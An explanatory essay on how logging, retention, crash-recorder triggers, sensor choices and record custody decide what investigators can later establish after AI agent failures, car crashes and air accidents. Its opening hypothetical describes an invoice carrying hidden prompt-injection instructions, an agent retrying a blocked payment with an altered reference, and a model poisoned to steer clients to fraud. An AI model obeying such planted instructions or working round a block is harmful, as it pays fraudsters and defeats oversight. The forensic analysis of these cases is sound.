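# Design choices that destroy evidence needed for AI accountability

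## What investigators need after an AI failure

When an AI system causes harm, somebody has to work out what it did, why it did it and who is responsible. Like investigators of plane crashes and bank frauds, they depend on records made before there was anything to investigate. Software keeps only the records its designers set it up to keep. The designers decide which events to record, how long the records are kept, where they are stored and who can alter them, often for reasons of cost, speed or privacy. AI accountability means that others can make a person or organisation explain what a system did and bear the consequences, and it depends on those early decisions.

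In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler pays its suppliers through an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. The agent reads the accounts inbox, looks suppliers up in a database and sends payments through the bank's software. A software vendor built it around an outside provider's language model. An email arrives with an invoice for £18,400, apparently from a packaging company the wholesaler has used for years, and a note that the company's bank details have changed. The agent pays the invoice, and three weeks later the real packaging company calls about an unpaid bill.

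Several explanations fit these facts. The invoice may have contained hidden instructions for any AI reading it to skip the usual checks, an attack called prompt injection. It may have been an ordinary forgery that the agent failed to detect. A clerk may have approved the new account in a hurry, or the provider may have changed the model the week before. Blame and liability for the loss depend on which explanation is correct. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), a paper on securing a popular open-source agent, warns that prompt injection and harmful error are difficult to distinguish afterwards without a record of the agent's decisions. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) say investigators should also consider the possibility that there was no attack and a model working as intended produced a harmful result.

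An investigator needs logs and traces to choose between competing explanations of a failure. A log is a record of events that a system writes automatically as it runs. A trace records, in order, the inputs, reasoning, tool calls, results and outputs of one agent run.

| Question | Record that answers it | What it would settle about the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The trace of tool calls, with their details and results, checked against the bank's log | Which account the agent paid, and after how many attempts |
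| What was the system given? | The email and attachment, the database entries and the full text that reached the model | Whether the invoice contained hidden instructions |
| Why did it act? | The chain of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action) and the results of any checks | Whether the changed bank details played any part in the decision |
| Which version ran? | A log of model versions, instructions, settings and available tools | Whether the behaviour began with an update |
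| Who authorised it? | Approvals of this payment, and of the rule that let the agent pay | Whether a clerk approved it, and who set the spending limit |
| Who could have stopped it? | Permission settings, alerts and the names of those who received them | Whether anyone saw a warning before the money left |

A long log can still leave half of that table blank. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. It also proves a theorem about rules. Suppose the wholesaler forbids payments to a changed bank account without a person's approval. An auditor who checks the record against this rule can conclude that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record is insufficient to tell. If every relevant entry lacks a field that the rule depends on, here the approval, the auditor can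 only reach the third verdict, however many other events the log holds. Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", but it means that whoever chooses the log's fields decides which rules anyone can later enforce.

Investigators also need to know the order of events. If the agent tried to pay, was blocked, changed the payment reference and tried again, the final payment looks normal unless the trace kept the failed attempt. For this reason, *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for a single recoverable chain from the user's request through retrieved data, reasoning, tool calls and human approval to the final action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for developers to log the plans that an agent rejected, but leaves the organisations that deploy the agent to protect the logs.

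### A full record of a model nobody can explain

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes its model of accountability from the scholar Mark Bovens. An actor owes an account of its conduct to a forum, which can question the actor and impose consequences. The wholesaler might owe such an account to its insurer, and the software vendor to the wholesaler, while a court could demand one from all of them.

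This is different from explainability, which concerns whether anyone can understand how a model reaches its outputs, though people often confuse the two. Perhaps nobody can say exactly why the wholesaler's language model accepted the new bank details. If the agent saved every email, tool call and approval, an investigator could still reconstruct the events of that Tuesday minute by minute. A ten-line program that pays any invoice bearing a known supplier's name would be easy to understand, but if it kept no log, an investigator would know how it handles a given invoice without knowing which invoices it received.

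Cobbe and colleagues find a precedent in English administrative law, under which public officials have no general duty to give reasons for their decisions. Judges mostly examine the process instead, including what information the official considered, whether it was accurate, and whether the official improperly handed the decision to someone else. Courts have managed to review human decisions this way without an account of the official's thinking. An explanation of the model would still help with the "why" row of the table, but it would help little with the other rows.

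Transparency, by contrast, concerns what outsiders get to see. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (Cofone, 2026) describes nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed against a refusal of cover won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in five hundred appealed. The company had both figures but kept them to itself, and it resisted disclosure for years until a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to produce internal documents in March 2026. The court could repair this failure of transparency, though late, because the files existed, whereas no court can make a company hand over files that its software never wrote.

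### What traceability asks for

Joshua Kroll's definition of traceability in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) covers much more than logs. It requires establishing how a system worked, how it was created and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. In the invoice case, investigators would need to look beyond the events of that Tuesday to the meeting where somebody decided that the agent could pay sums of this size unattended, and to the reasons for that decision.

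Writers on agents tend to use "traceability" more narrowly. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) uses it to mean the ability to reconstruct an output or action from the inputs, intermediate decisions, memory and tool calls that led to it. That definition covers what the agent did on the Tuesday but not what people decided at the meeting. Kroll's version suits accountability better because the people at the meeting, unlike an agent, can pay damages or lose their jobs. Even a perfect trace is not enough, though. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) cites a US government standard that requires each security-relevant action to be traceable to the entity on whose behalf a system took it. A link from the payment to a clerk's account would satisfy that standard, but somebody would still have to judge whether the payment was justified.

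*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) divides the necessary records into two kinds, consistent with Kroll's definition. Records from a system describe how it ran, while records about a system cover how people commissioned, built, tested and deployed it. Both help people investigate a decision, contest it or obtain redress, so the packaging company has an interest in the wholesaler's files too. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that audit trails should record approvals, waivers and the reasons for them as separate entries alongside the technical ones. According to the paper, this information is often scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and email threads, which makes it hard to assemble a timeline.

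Cobbe and colleagues ask that records be relevant to the account somebody will owe, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to whoever has to judge it. They warn that indiscriminate data can hide as much as it reveals, and that incomplete records can lead an investigator to the wrong part of the process. They also insist on recording what actually happens. Even if, according to the wholesaler's manual, a clerk reviews every change of bank details, the investigator needs evidence that a clerk did so on the Tuesday. Much of the trouble is unintentional, and Cobbe and colleagues coin the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where designers and managers simply do not think to record something.

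Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 87% said their organisation automatically records information about its system. Only 15% thought it was failing to record something it should, and 16% said it had found problems in its records, such as missing details or inconsistencies. These are self-reports from people recruited online, most of whom had five years' experience or less. The most common purpose of the records, named by 74%, was to monitor or improve performance. Records that serve that purpose well may never have been examined by anyone trying to challenge them. One respondent described colleagues who altered data in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit.

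### Five ways that design loses evidence

Design choices can deprive an investigator of usable evidence in five ways: the system never records the event, the record expires, the system discards an intermediate step, only an interested party holds the record, and nobody can trust the record or rerun the system.

Suppose the agent is meant to compare the bank details on an invoice with those in the supplier database, but the vendor wrote no code to log the comparison. The investigator then cannot tell whether the check failed or never ran. Nian and colleagues consider this an open problem and suggest that systems may need to mark when each phase of a run begins and ends. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) cites an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for teams of agents, that recovered no structured log of tool calls. Its researchers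 had not treated such records as a category of evidence, and the framework had dropped its runtime logging in any case.

A record can be lost simply because its retention window, the time before a system deletes or overwrites it, has ended. If the wholesaler's window is fourteen days, the log of the payment disappears a week before the packaging company calls. Real windows can be far shorter. Gruber and Hilgert analyzed OpenClaw and found a fixed rule in its code that deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours. The session transcripts last longer, but the logs contain one of the few lists of the tools available to the model in a given run.

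When a system discards an intermediate step, investigators may have the input and the result but not what connects them. The wholesaler has the email and the bank statement, but not the text the software extracted from the invoice or the reasoning that followed. OpenClaw does not permanently store the full text the model receives at each step, and several model providers return only summaries of the reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's actions into those a user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it began on its own, and those nobody can classify. Without the intermediate steps, the payment probably belongs in the last group. An older checklist, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), calls for developers of systems with unpredictable outputs to store intermediate states where traceability requires it, or to justify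 not doing so.

A record may also exist but be held by a company with a stake in the outcome. Whoever has custody of a record, meaning they physically or legally hold it, decides who sees it. If the vendor keeps the agent's traces on its own servers, the wholesaler must ask for evidence from a company that may owe it £18,400. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through a similar scenario, in which a financial firm's agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider, which has access to the training data, concludes with high confidence that poisoned examples caused the fault. The firm reaches medium confidence from its logs, and an outside regulator reaches low confidence. The incident, like the invoice, is hypothetical and the grades are illustrative, but they reflect a general problem, which is that the evidence that best explains a failure usually stays with the provider.

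Finally, the investigator may hold a complete record but be unable to rely on it. A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since the system wrote it. If the wholesaler's administrators can edit the payment log without leaving a trace, the log is weak evidence in a dispute about what they did. Replay, which means running the same system again on the same inputs, may not reproduce what happened. The provider may have updated the model since that Tuesday without telling anyone, and even an unchanged agent can vary. When Gruber and Hilgert gave OpenClaw the same request for a reminder more than once, with every condition they could control held fixed, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file.

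Some lost evidence can be recovered. Nian and colleagues had several agents produce a text together, removed the names and logs, and then used faint statistical signals in each agent's choice of words to identify who wrote what. With the key to those signals, an auditor could assign 82 to 87% of the tokens, or word fragments, to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, correct attribution was 21 to 25%, compared with about 4% at best for other methods. However, the signals have to be in the text from the start, so this method also depends on a design choice, and it cannot recreate an approval field that nobody captured.

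Loss by design differs from deletion after the event. In the five situations above, the software ran as configured, and the evidence was lost without anyone having to destroy it. If the wholesaler's IT manager hears about the missing £18,400 and then wipes the trace, there is a culprit and a date, and the law may treat the act as spoliation, the destruction of evidence that one had a duty to keep. Deletion can also leave marks. Gruber and Hilgert note that tool calls present in OpenClaw's logs but absent from its transcripts may indicate tampering. A system that never wrote the entry anywhere produces no such mismatch. Some cases fall in between. If the packaging company had called on day ten, the payment log would still have existed, and somebody at the wholesaler could have switched off the timer that was due to delete it four days later.

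## Removed sensors and the limits of car crash recorders

A car's crash recorder, called an event data recorder (EDR), overwrites its data within seconds. It saves the data only when it detects a trigger, a condition its designers defined in advance as a crash. Nearly every new car in the US has an EDR, and two decades of crash investigations have shown what these devices fail to record.

The EDR usually sits inside the module that controls the airbags. *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how it records a crash. While the car is running, the module stores readings such as speed and braking in a temporary memory buffer, continually replacing old readings with new ones. When a crash triggers the recorder, the module copies the buffer into permanent memory. The crash may have cut off the car's battery, so capacitors,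 which store a small charge, have to supply enough power to finish the copy. The module locks the record if an airbag fired, but a later event can overwrite the record of a milder crash.

The federal regulation on EDRs, 49 CFR Part 563, requires the recorder to save 15 items when the car's speed changes by 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or when an airbag or similar single-use restraint fires, whichever comes first. Three of the items are the car's speed, the accelerator position and whether the brake was on before the crash. Others cover how sharply the car's speed changed, whether the driver's seat belt was fastened, whether the airbag warning lamp was on and when each front airbag fired. The rest include the number of impacts and whether the recording finished. None of the items covers the road ahead, what the car's sensors detected there, or any system that steers or brakes for the driver.

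### Twenty seconds instead of five

Part 563 originally required five seconds of pre-crash data at two readings a second. At 74 mph, a car covers about 165 metres in that time and more than 16 metres between readings. In 2015 Congress told NHTSA to find out how many seconds of data investigators need. Researchers at Virginia Tech examined EDR records and found that five seconds of data missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes where the car left the road. Using separate studies of everyday driving, they calculated that 20 seconds would capture what drivers did before the crash in 90% of cases.

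The 2024 rule therefore requires 20 seconds of data at ten readings a second, or 201 readings of each item. This raises the total for the three compulsory items from 33 values to 603, which NHTSA estimated would take about 570 more bytes of memory. General Motors objected that its recorders save 46 pre-crash items, and that recording all of them at the new rate would increase each record from about 720 bytes to 8,260. NHTSA answered that only the items listed in the regulation had to meet the new rate.

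The original compliance date was 1 September 2027. After manufacturers petitioned against it, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) replaced it with a phase-in. A quarter of each large manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles must comply from 1 September 2028, half from 1 September 2029, three quarters from 2030 and all from 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032.

The dispute over this delay exposed a weakness in the regulation. Part 563 applies only to cars that have an EDR, and no federal rule requires one. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, warned that companies might disable recorders they could not redesign in time, and NHTSA cited this risk as a reason for the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the change needed only minimal software work and a little memory. NHTSA's own cost estimate of $0.87 to $2.20 a vehicle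 supports that view, but manufacturers could still lawfully disable the recorders. In 2012 NHTSA had proposed making EDRs compulsory, but it withdrew the proposal in 2019 because almost every new car already had one.

### Who was driving

More seconds of speed and pedal data would have done little to explain a crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph under Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when it hit the trailer of a truck turning across its path, killing the car's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, describes the crash in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The car had no event data recorder (EDR).

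The car's computer logged far more than an EDR would have. Tesla gave investigators 53 variables covering the 42 hours before the crash. These showed that Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The driver's last action, 1 minute 51 seconds before impact, was to raise the cruising speed.

If investigators had only the 15 items in Part 563, even over the 20 seconds the rule now specifies, they would have seen a steady 74 mph and no braking. That pattern fits both Autopilot and ordinary cruise control with an inattentive driver. The NTSB concluded that the 15 items could not settle even "the simplest questions of who/what controlled an automated vehicle" in a crash. Tesla's log could settle them, but only Tesla's software could read it, so the NTSB had to rely on the manufacturer to retrieve and interpret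 evidence about its own product. The same dependence came up in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over another fatal Autopilot crash.

Regulators outside the US have turned to a separate recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), to record whether a person or the automated system was driving. TRL, a British transport research organisation, compares it to an aircraft's "black box". An EDR saves continuous measurements around a crash, whereas a DSSAD writes time-stamped flags that show whether the automated system was in control, when it began an emergency manoeuvre and whether it asked the person to take over.

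Suppose a DSSAD records a takeover request at 14:31:45 and the driver taking control at 14:31:52, and the EDR triggers two seconds later. Investigators would know that the driver was in control at impact, and could ask whether seven seconds' warning and two seconds at the wheel gave the driver a fair chance to avoid the crash. The EDR alone would show that the car braked late, but not whether the driver or the automated system braked.

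The United Nations (2020) introduced a DSSAD requirement in Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping and came into force on 22 January 2021. Its forum on vehicle rules adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). The new regulation also requires a DSSAD (UN News, 2026). During drafting, a working group agreed to require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Images would be a considerable addition, since the definition of an EDR on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, excludes audio and video.

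None of this would have helped at Williston, because the UN rules cover systems that can drive without constant supervision. Autopilot is a "Level 2" system, which steers and controls speed but needs a driver to supervise throughout. The EU covers much of that gap through the EDR, which all new passenger cars there have needed since July 2024. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), European EDRs must record the state of crash-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before the trigger. Those systems include adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, so the record would in effect show whether a Level 2 system was on.

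### What became of the recommendations

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked the US Department of Transportation to define the data investigators need to understand automated control in a crash. It asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new cars, and to make manufacturers report crashes and miles driven with automation on. The NTSB can recommend these measures but cannot order them. By 2020 it had classified the government's response to all three recommendations as unacceptable.

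The 2024 rule gave NHTSA an opportunity to require new kinds of data from crash recorders. Several commenters said that such data would explain more crashes than longer recordings of the existing kinds, and the NTSB said that crashes involving driver assistance called for more data than Part 563 required. NHTSA agreed that additional data might help but said it was outside the scope of the rule, because Congress had asked only how long recorders should record. In autumn 2024, the government's agenda included a plan to consult on data about partial automation, but NHTSA dropped the plan in 2025.

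In March 2026 the NTSB closed the three recommendations as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded" and wrote new ones. In letters of 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to amend Part 563 so that every new Level 2 car records whether the system was available, whether it was on or had blocked an attempt to switch it on, what alerts it gave the driver and what faults it had. It also asked that cars automatically notify their manufacturer of serious crashes. A week later, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a summary on the NTSB's website, listed both requests as open.

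Two fatal crashes in early 2024 prompted the new recommendations. Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, first in San Antonio and then in Philadelphia. The San Antonio car's EDR worked as intended and saved five seconds of data, which showed no braking and a speed of 74.7 mph at impact. Ford had also chosen to record the state of the automatic emergency braking, so the NTSB could tell that the driver had not disabled it and that the system had detected no hazard and therefore had not requested braking.

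The module that should have stored BlueCruise's own data saved nothing from that crash. Investigators had no images from the forward camera and no record of what each type of sensor had detected ahead or with what confidence. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power had prevented the recording, but police photographs show the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, and the NTSB could not establish why the data was missing. In Philadelphia the same kind of module did record the crash, but it was designed to save only the last two seconds before impact, with very low-resolution forward images.

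The NTSB said that without Ford's support, neither it nor the police could even have determined whether BlueCruise was on. Ford told CNN, in a statement carried by KVIA, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is weak reassurance about the San Antonio crash, because the missing record would have shown how the system's sensors performed.

### Crashes the manufacturer never hears about

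Many cars also send data to their manufacturer over a mobile network. This telemetry can preserve evidence when nobody downloads the recorder, and regulators use it to judge how often cars crash while using a system such as Autopilot. NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot found large gaps in Tesla's telemetry. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla does not learn of every Autopilot crash, or even every severe one. The data arrive only if the car has a suitable signal and its antenna survives. Even then, Tesla mostly receives data from crashes that fire an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. NHTSA's review of 2021 US crash data found that airbags deployed in only 18% of crashes reported to police.

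If cars sent data only when an airbag fired, 180 of 1,000 police-reported crashes would qualify. NHTSA gives no figure for lost connections, but if one in ten of those transmissions failed, the manufacturer would receive 162 records and no data on the other 838 crashes. If one in four failed, it would receive 135. The trigger accounts for most of the loss in both cases, and better mobile coverage could never raise the total above 180.

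This is a rough illustration. The 18% describes all makes of car, and seat-belt tensioners can fire in crashes where airbags do not, so Tesla's true share is probably higher. When a car fails to transmit its data, the data also stay in the car, where an investigator may still find them. The losses are unlikely to be random, though, because antennas break in violent crashes.

The gaps also distort crash statistics. In the example, a company that counted only the 162 crashes it received data on would report about a sixth of the true crash rate. NHTSA notes that Tesla typically bases its published rates on crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed. The same trigger applies to Autopilot and other Tesla driving, so comparing the two is reasonable in that respect. Comparing Autopilot's rate with one for all police-reported crashes would make the cars look several times safer than they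 are.

A manufacturer that collects even less data can look even safer. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes, including all fatal ones, if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds before the crash. By the end of 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents and Ford 35. Telemetry alerted Tesla to 83% of its incidents, while Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum. The NTSB acknowledges that the systems may perform differently, but considers a gap this large a sign that other companies are missing crashes.

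NHTSA could not always work out what had happened, even in the crashes it knew about. It reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was on, and excluded 131 (about 14%) as indeterminate, including four fatal crashes. It also studied in detail 143 crashes in which the front of a Tesla had hit something in its path. In 34 of these, it lacked the data to measure how long the hazard had been visible.

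### Whether removing a sensor destroys evidence

In May 2021 Tesla stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y in North America, and the Model S and Model X followed in 2022. In October 2022 it also began removing the ultrasonic sensors in the bumpers, which use sound to measure the distance to nearby objects. Since then its driver assistance has relied on cameras.

Tesla's stated reasons concern engineering. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argued in April 2021 that cameras are far more precise than radar, so it was better to improve them than to reconcile two sensors that disagree. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, told a conference that June that stray radar readings had caused cars to slow down for bridges. Karpathy later added that every extra sensor brings costs in parts, calibration and software. When Tesla dropped the ultrasonic sensors, it said that software which maps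 the space around the car from camera images would replace them. Whether cameras alone are as safe is a separate dispute. The claim that their removal also destroys evidence depends on four premises:

1. The sensor would have measured something that the remaining sensors did not.
2. The car would have saved the measurement.
3. Investigators could have obtained and read it.
4. It would have helped to answer a question about the crash.

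Radar satisfies the first premise because it measures distance and relative speed directly, whereas software has to estimate both from camera images. It gets distance from the time a radio echo takes to return and relative speed from the change in the echo's frequency, and it works in darkness and fog as well as in daylight. Ultrasonic sensors also measure distance directly, but only to about eight metres, which a car at 74 mph covers in a quarter of a second. They could provide useful evidence about a collision in a car park, where an airbag is unlikely to fire and the car may therefore save nothing.

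It is much less certain that the car would have saved the measurement. Part 563 does not require a recorder to save radar data, so a manufacturer can use radar for braking and comply without keeping any of its data. The Williston car had both a radar and a camera. Musk said after the crash that Tesla's radar processing ignored objects that looked like overhead road signs, to avoid false braking. The NTSB found no record that the system had identified the truck, which is equally consistent with the radar missing the trailer and with the software filtering out its echo.

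Access depends on the manufacturer, as Williston and the Ford crashes both showed. Removing a sensor makes no difference to that.

The value of the missing data depends on what investigators want to know. A central question for NHTSA in EA22002 was whether an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in time. Using video from the cars' cameras, among other evidence, it found that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of 109 crashes. Radar data could not have shown what a person would have seen. But in October 2024, NHTSA opened another investigation, into whether Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance software copes with glare, fog and airborne dust. In those conditions, independent distance measurements from radar could help show whether the software had misjudged what was ahead.

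Removing radar takes away a possible source of evidence, but whether any evidence is lost depends on what the car would have logged. NHTSA attributes the gaps in Tesla's crash data to triggers, mobile signals and damaged antennas, and does not mention missing sensors. The claim that removing radar has hampered an investigation is still an inference about what radar data might have shown.

Removing radar can make an investigation simpler in one respect. If cameras are the only sensors covering the road and the car keeps their raw video, investigators have all the data the software received about the scene. Running the software on that video again could show whether it repeats the mistake. If a car uses both radar and cameras but saves only video, part of the software's input is missing and a replay is weaker evidence. The table compares three designs.

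| Design | What investigators could establish | What would remain unknown | Closest real example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar fitted, readings not saved | How the car moved, and whether it braked | Whether the radar detected the hazard and the software ignored it | San Antonio, where the module that stores sensor detections saved nothing |
| No radar, raw video kept | What was visible, for how long, and what the software had to work with | Exact distances, and anything that darkness or glare hid from the cameras | NHTSA's use of onboard video in EA22002, though some of those cars also had radar |
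| Only the computed list of objects kept | What the software concluded was on the road | Whether an object missing from the list was really absent | Williston, where no images of the crash survived |

The car that keeps its video is the most useful to an investigator, even though it has the fewest sensors. An object list is weakest in the cases that matter most, because a truck that the software failed to detect leaves the same record as an empty road. Video can also leave gaps. The Philadelphia module saved one forward image a second, and a car at 72 mph travels about 32 metres between images.

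### What Uber's software discarded and its log preserved

Driving software constantly discards information, but this need not harm an investigation if the log is separate. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go next. It did not determine that she was in the car's path and that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

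The software had stopped using the pedestrian's earlier positions, but they were still in the log, which also recorded each detection, label and predicted path with its time. This let the NTSB follow the error almost step by step. The sensors had detected her in time, and the fault lay in how the software handled the changing labels. If Uber had saved only the system's last conclusion, investigators would have seen a bicycle in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact and might have blamed the sensors for detecting her late. A camera inside the car also showed that the safety operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, had been looking down for much of the approach.

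An ordinary EDR might have saved nothing. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (about 63 km/h). A two-tonne car that strikes an 80 kg person at that speed slows by about 2.4 km/h from the impact itself, well below the 8 km/h that Part 563 sets as the trigger. The recorder would have kept overwriting its buffer unless an airbag fired or something else slowed the car sharply enough.

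## Flight recorders, AI logs and records that expire

A car's crash recorder saves data only when triggered, but an aircraft's recorders run from when the aircraft powers up until the power goes off. An airliner carries two. The flight data recorder saves dozens of readings several times a second, including altitude, speed and the positions of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder saves radio calls, the pilots' conversation and any other sounds that reach a microphone, usually on the overhead instrument panel. Investigators can use the background noise to estimate engine speed, or hear in it a stall warning or the landing gear going down.

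Each recorder stores its data on memory chips inside an armoured, insulated case. The case has to withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and fires of more than 1,000 °C. Manufacturers paint it bright orange, and most recorders carry a beacon that sends out sound pulses underwater until its battery runs down.

In the 1950s David Warren, an Australian chemist, was helping to investigate the unexplained loss of several Comets, the first jet airliners, when he realised that a cockpit recording might have shown what went wrong. His prototype attracted little interest at first. After another unexplained airliner crash, at Mackay in Queensland in 1960, the official inquiry recommended recorders, and Australia became the first country to make cockpit voice recording compulsory. The British government told its aircraft industry in 1963 that every civil airliner would need a data recorder,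 and voice recorders arrived in American cockpits in 1966. By contrast, the US has never required cars to carry recorders.

### The two-hour loop

The first American cockpit voice recorders kept 30 minutes of sound, and the requirement later rose to two hours. When the memory is full, the recorder writes over the oldest audio. Two hours is usually enough after a catastrophic crash, because the crash cuts the power and the recorder stops with the last two hours intact. After a lesser emergency, the aircraft lands and parks with its power still on, and the recorder keeps running and eventually overwrites the audio of the emergency unless somebody pulls its circuit breaker.

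Nobody pulled the cockpit voice recorder's breaker in time on 5 January 2024, when a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 climbing away from Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely with eight people slightly hurt. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), cabin pressure collapsed at 17:12:33, and the surviving audio begins at 18:31:29. Two days after the accident, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that the maintenance team had gone to pull the breaker "right at about the two-hour mark", as Cyprus Mail's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder* (2024) reported. The later figures suggest that the recorder ran for longer, because a two-hour recording that begins at 18:31 ends at about 20:31, more than three hours after the plug came off.

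The investigators still had plenty of evidence. The flight data recorder held about 68 hours of data, including the whole accident flight. A second, unprotected recorder, which airlines use for routine monitoring, had captured that flight and the eight before it. Boeing used data from this second recorder to estimate the forces on the plug, which helped explain how a plug without its bolts could stay in place for 154 flights while creeping upwards by fractions of an inch. The bolt holes were largely undamaged, and the NTSB concluded that all four securing bolts were missing before Boeing delivered the aircraft.

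The lost audio left a narrower question unanswered. The captain and a flight attendant had tried several times to speak over the interphone and failed, and the NTSB could not determine whether anything besides the noise in the aircraft was the cause. It therefore could not tell whether to fix equipment, procedures or training.

Another missing record hindered the investigation more. Boeing's staff had opened the plug at the factory so that others could repair some rivets. Company procedure required them to create a removal record, which would have prompted an inspection when the plug went back, but they did not, and none of the staff said they knew who had opened the plug. A longer voice recording would have helped with the interphone but could not have shown who opened the plug.

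The airline's manual already told crews to save the audio by pulling the circuit breakers of both recorders as soon as possible after an accident, if they could. The NTSB had asked for a requirement of this kind in 2002, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, responded the next year with advice to airlines. Two decades later, crews were still forgetting. Alaska Airlines has since made dispatchers and maintenance controllers share the responsibility, so that saving the evidence no longer depends on two pilots remembering to pull the breakers just after an emergency.

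Evidence from near misses is especially easy to lose, because the people involved may not realise that anything serious has happened. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. The recorder overwrote the audio of the approach before the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was. In October 2018 the NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders. By mid-2025 it had listed 22 investigations since that recommendation that overwritten audio had hampered. Ten concerned runway incursions, where an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be, and the NTSB notes late notification in three of those.

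### Twenty-five hours

The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) took effect on 2 February 2026. It raises the minimum from two hours to 25 for newly built aircraft, in stages:

| Aircraft that must already carry a voice recorder | 25 hours required if built |
|---|---|
| Airliners, and other transport aircraft with 30 or more passenger seats | From 16 May 2025, a date set by Congress |
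| Other aircraft of 27,000 kg or more with fewer than 30 seats | From 2 February 2027 |
| Lighter aircraft outside airline service | From 2 February 2029 |

In May 2026, the FAA published a correction that fixed only typographical and formatting errors. The EU acted earlier and requires 25 hours of recording on aircraft over 27,000 kg built after 1 January 2021, in line with a 2016 standard from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency.

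The American rule does not cover aircraft already in service, including the one in the Portland accident. A separate provision of the law Congress passed in May 2024 gives airlines until May 2030 to replace the two-hour recorders on those aircraft, and gives the FAA until May 2027 to write the matching regulation.

Cost can hardly explain the wait for 25-hour recorders. The FAA found that they cost at most $5,209 more than two-hour ones, and sometimes about the same. Memory has been cheap for years, though pilots have long worried about who might listen to the recordings.

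### When the recorder loses power

Both recorders on Jeju Air flight 2216 stopped about four minutes before it crashed, according to ABC News' *Black boxes from South Korea plane crash failed to record*. A longer loop would therefore have made no difference to the investigation. The Boeing 737-800 was arriving at Muan in South Korea from Thailand on 29 December 2024 with 181 people aboard. It landed on its belly, ran off the runway and hit a concrete structure that supported landing antennas, killing 179 people.

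The leading explanation was a total loss of electrical power. AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* notes that the aircraft stopped broadcasting its position at the same moment, which would be a strange coincidence if only the recorders had failed. According to The Jakarta Post's *Jeju Air crash black boxes stopped recording before flight crashed* (2025), South Korea's transport ministry said it would investigate the data loss as part of the accident inquiry.

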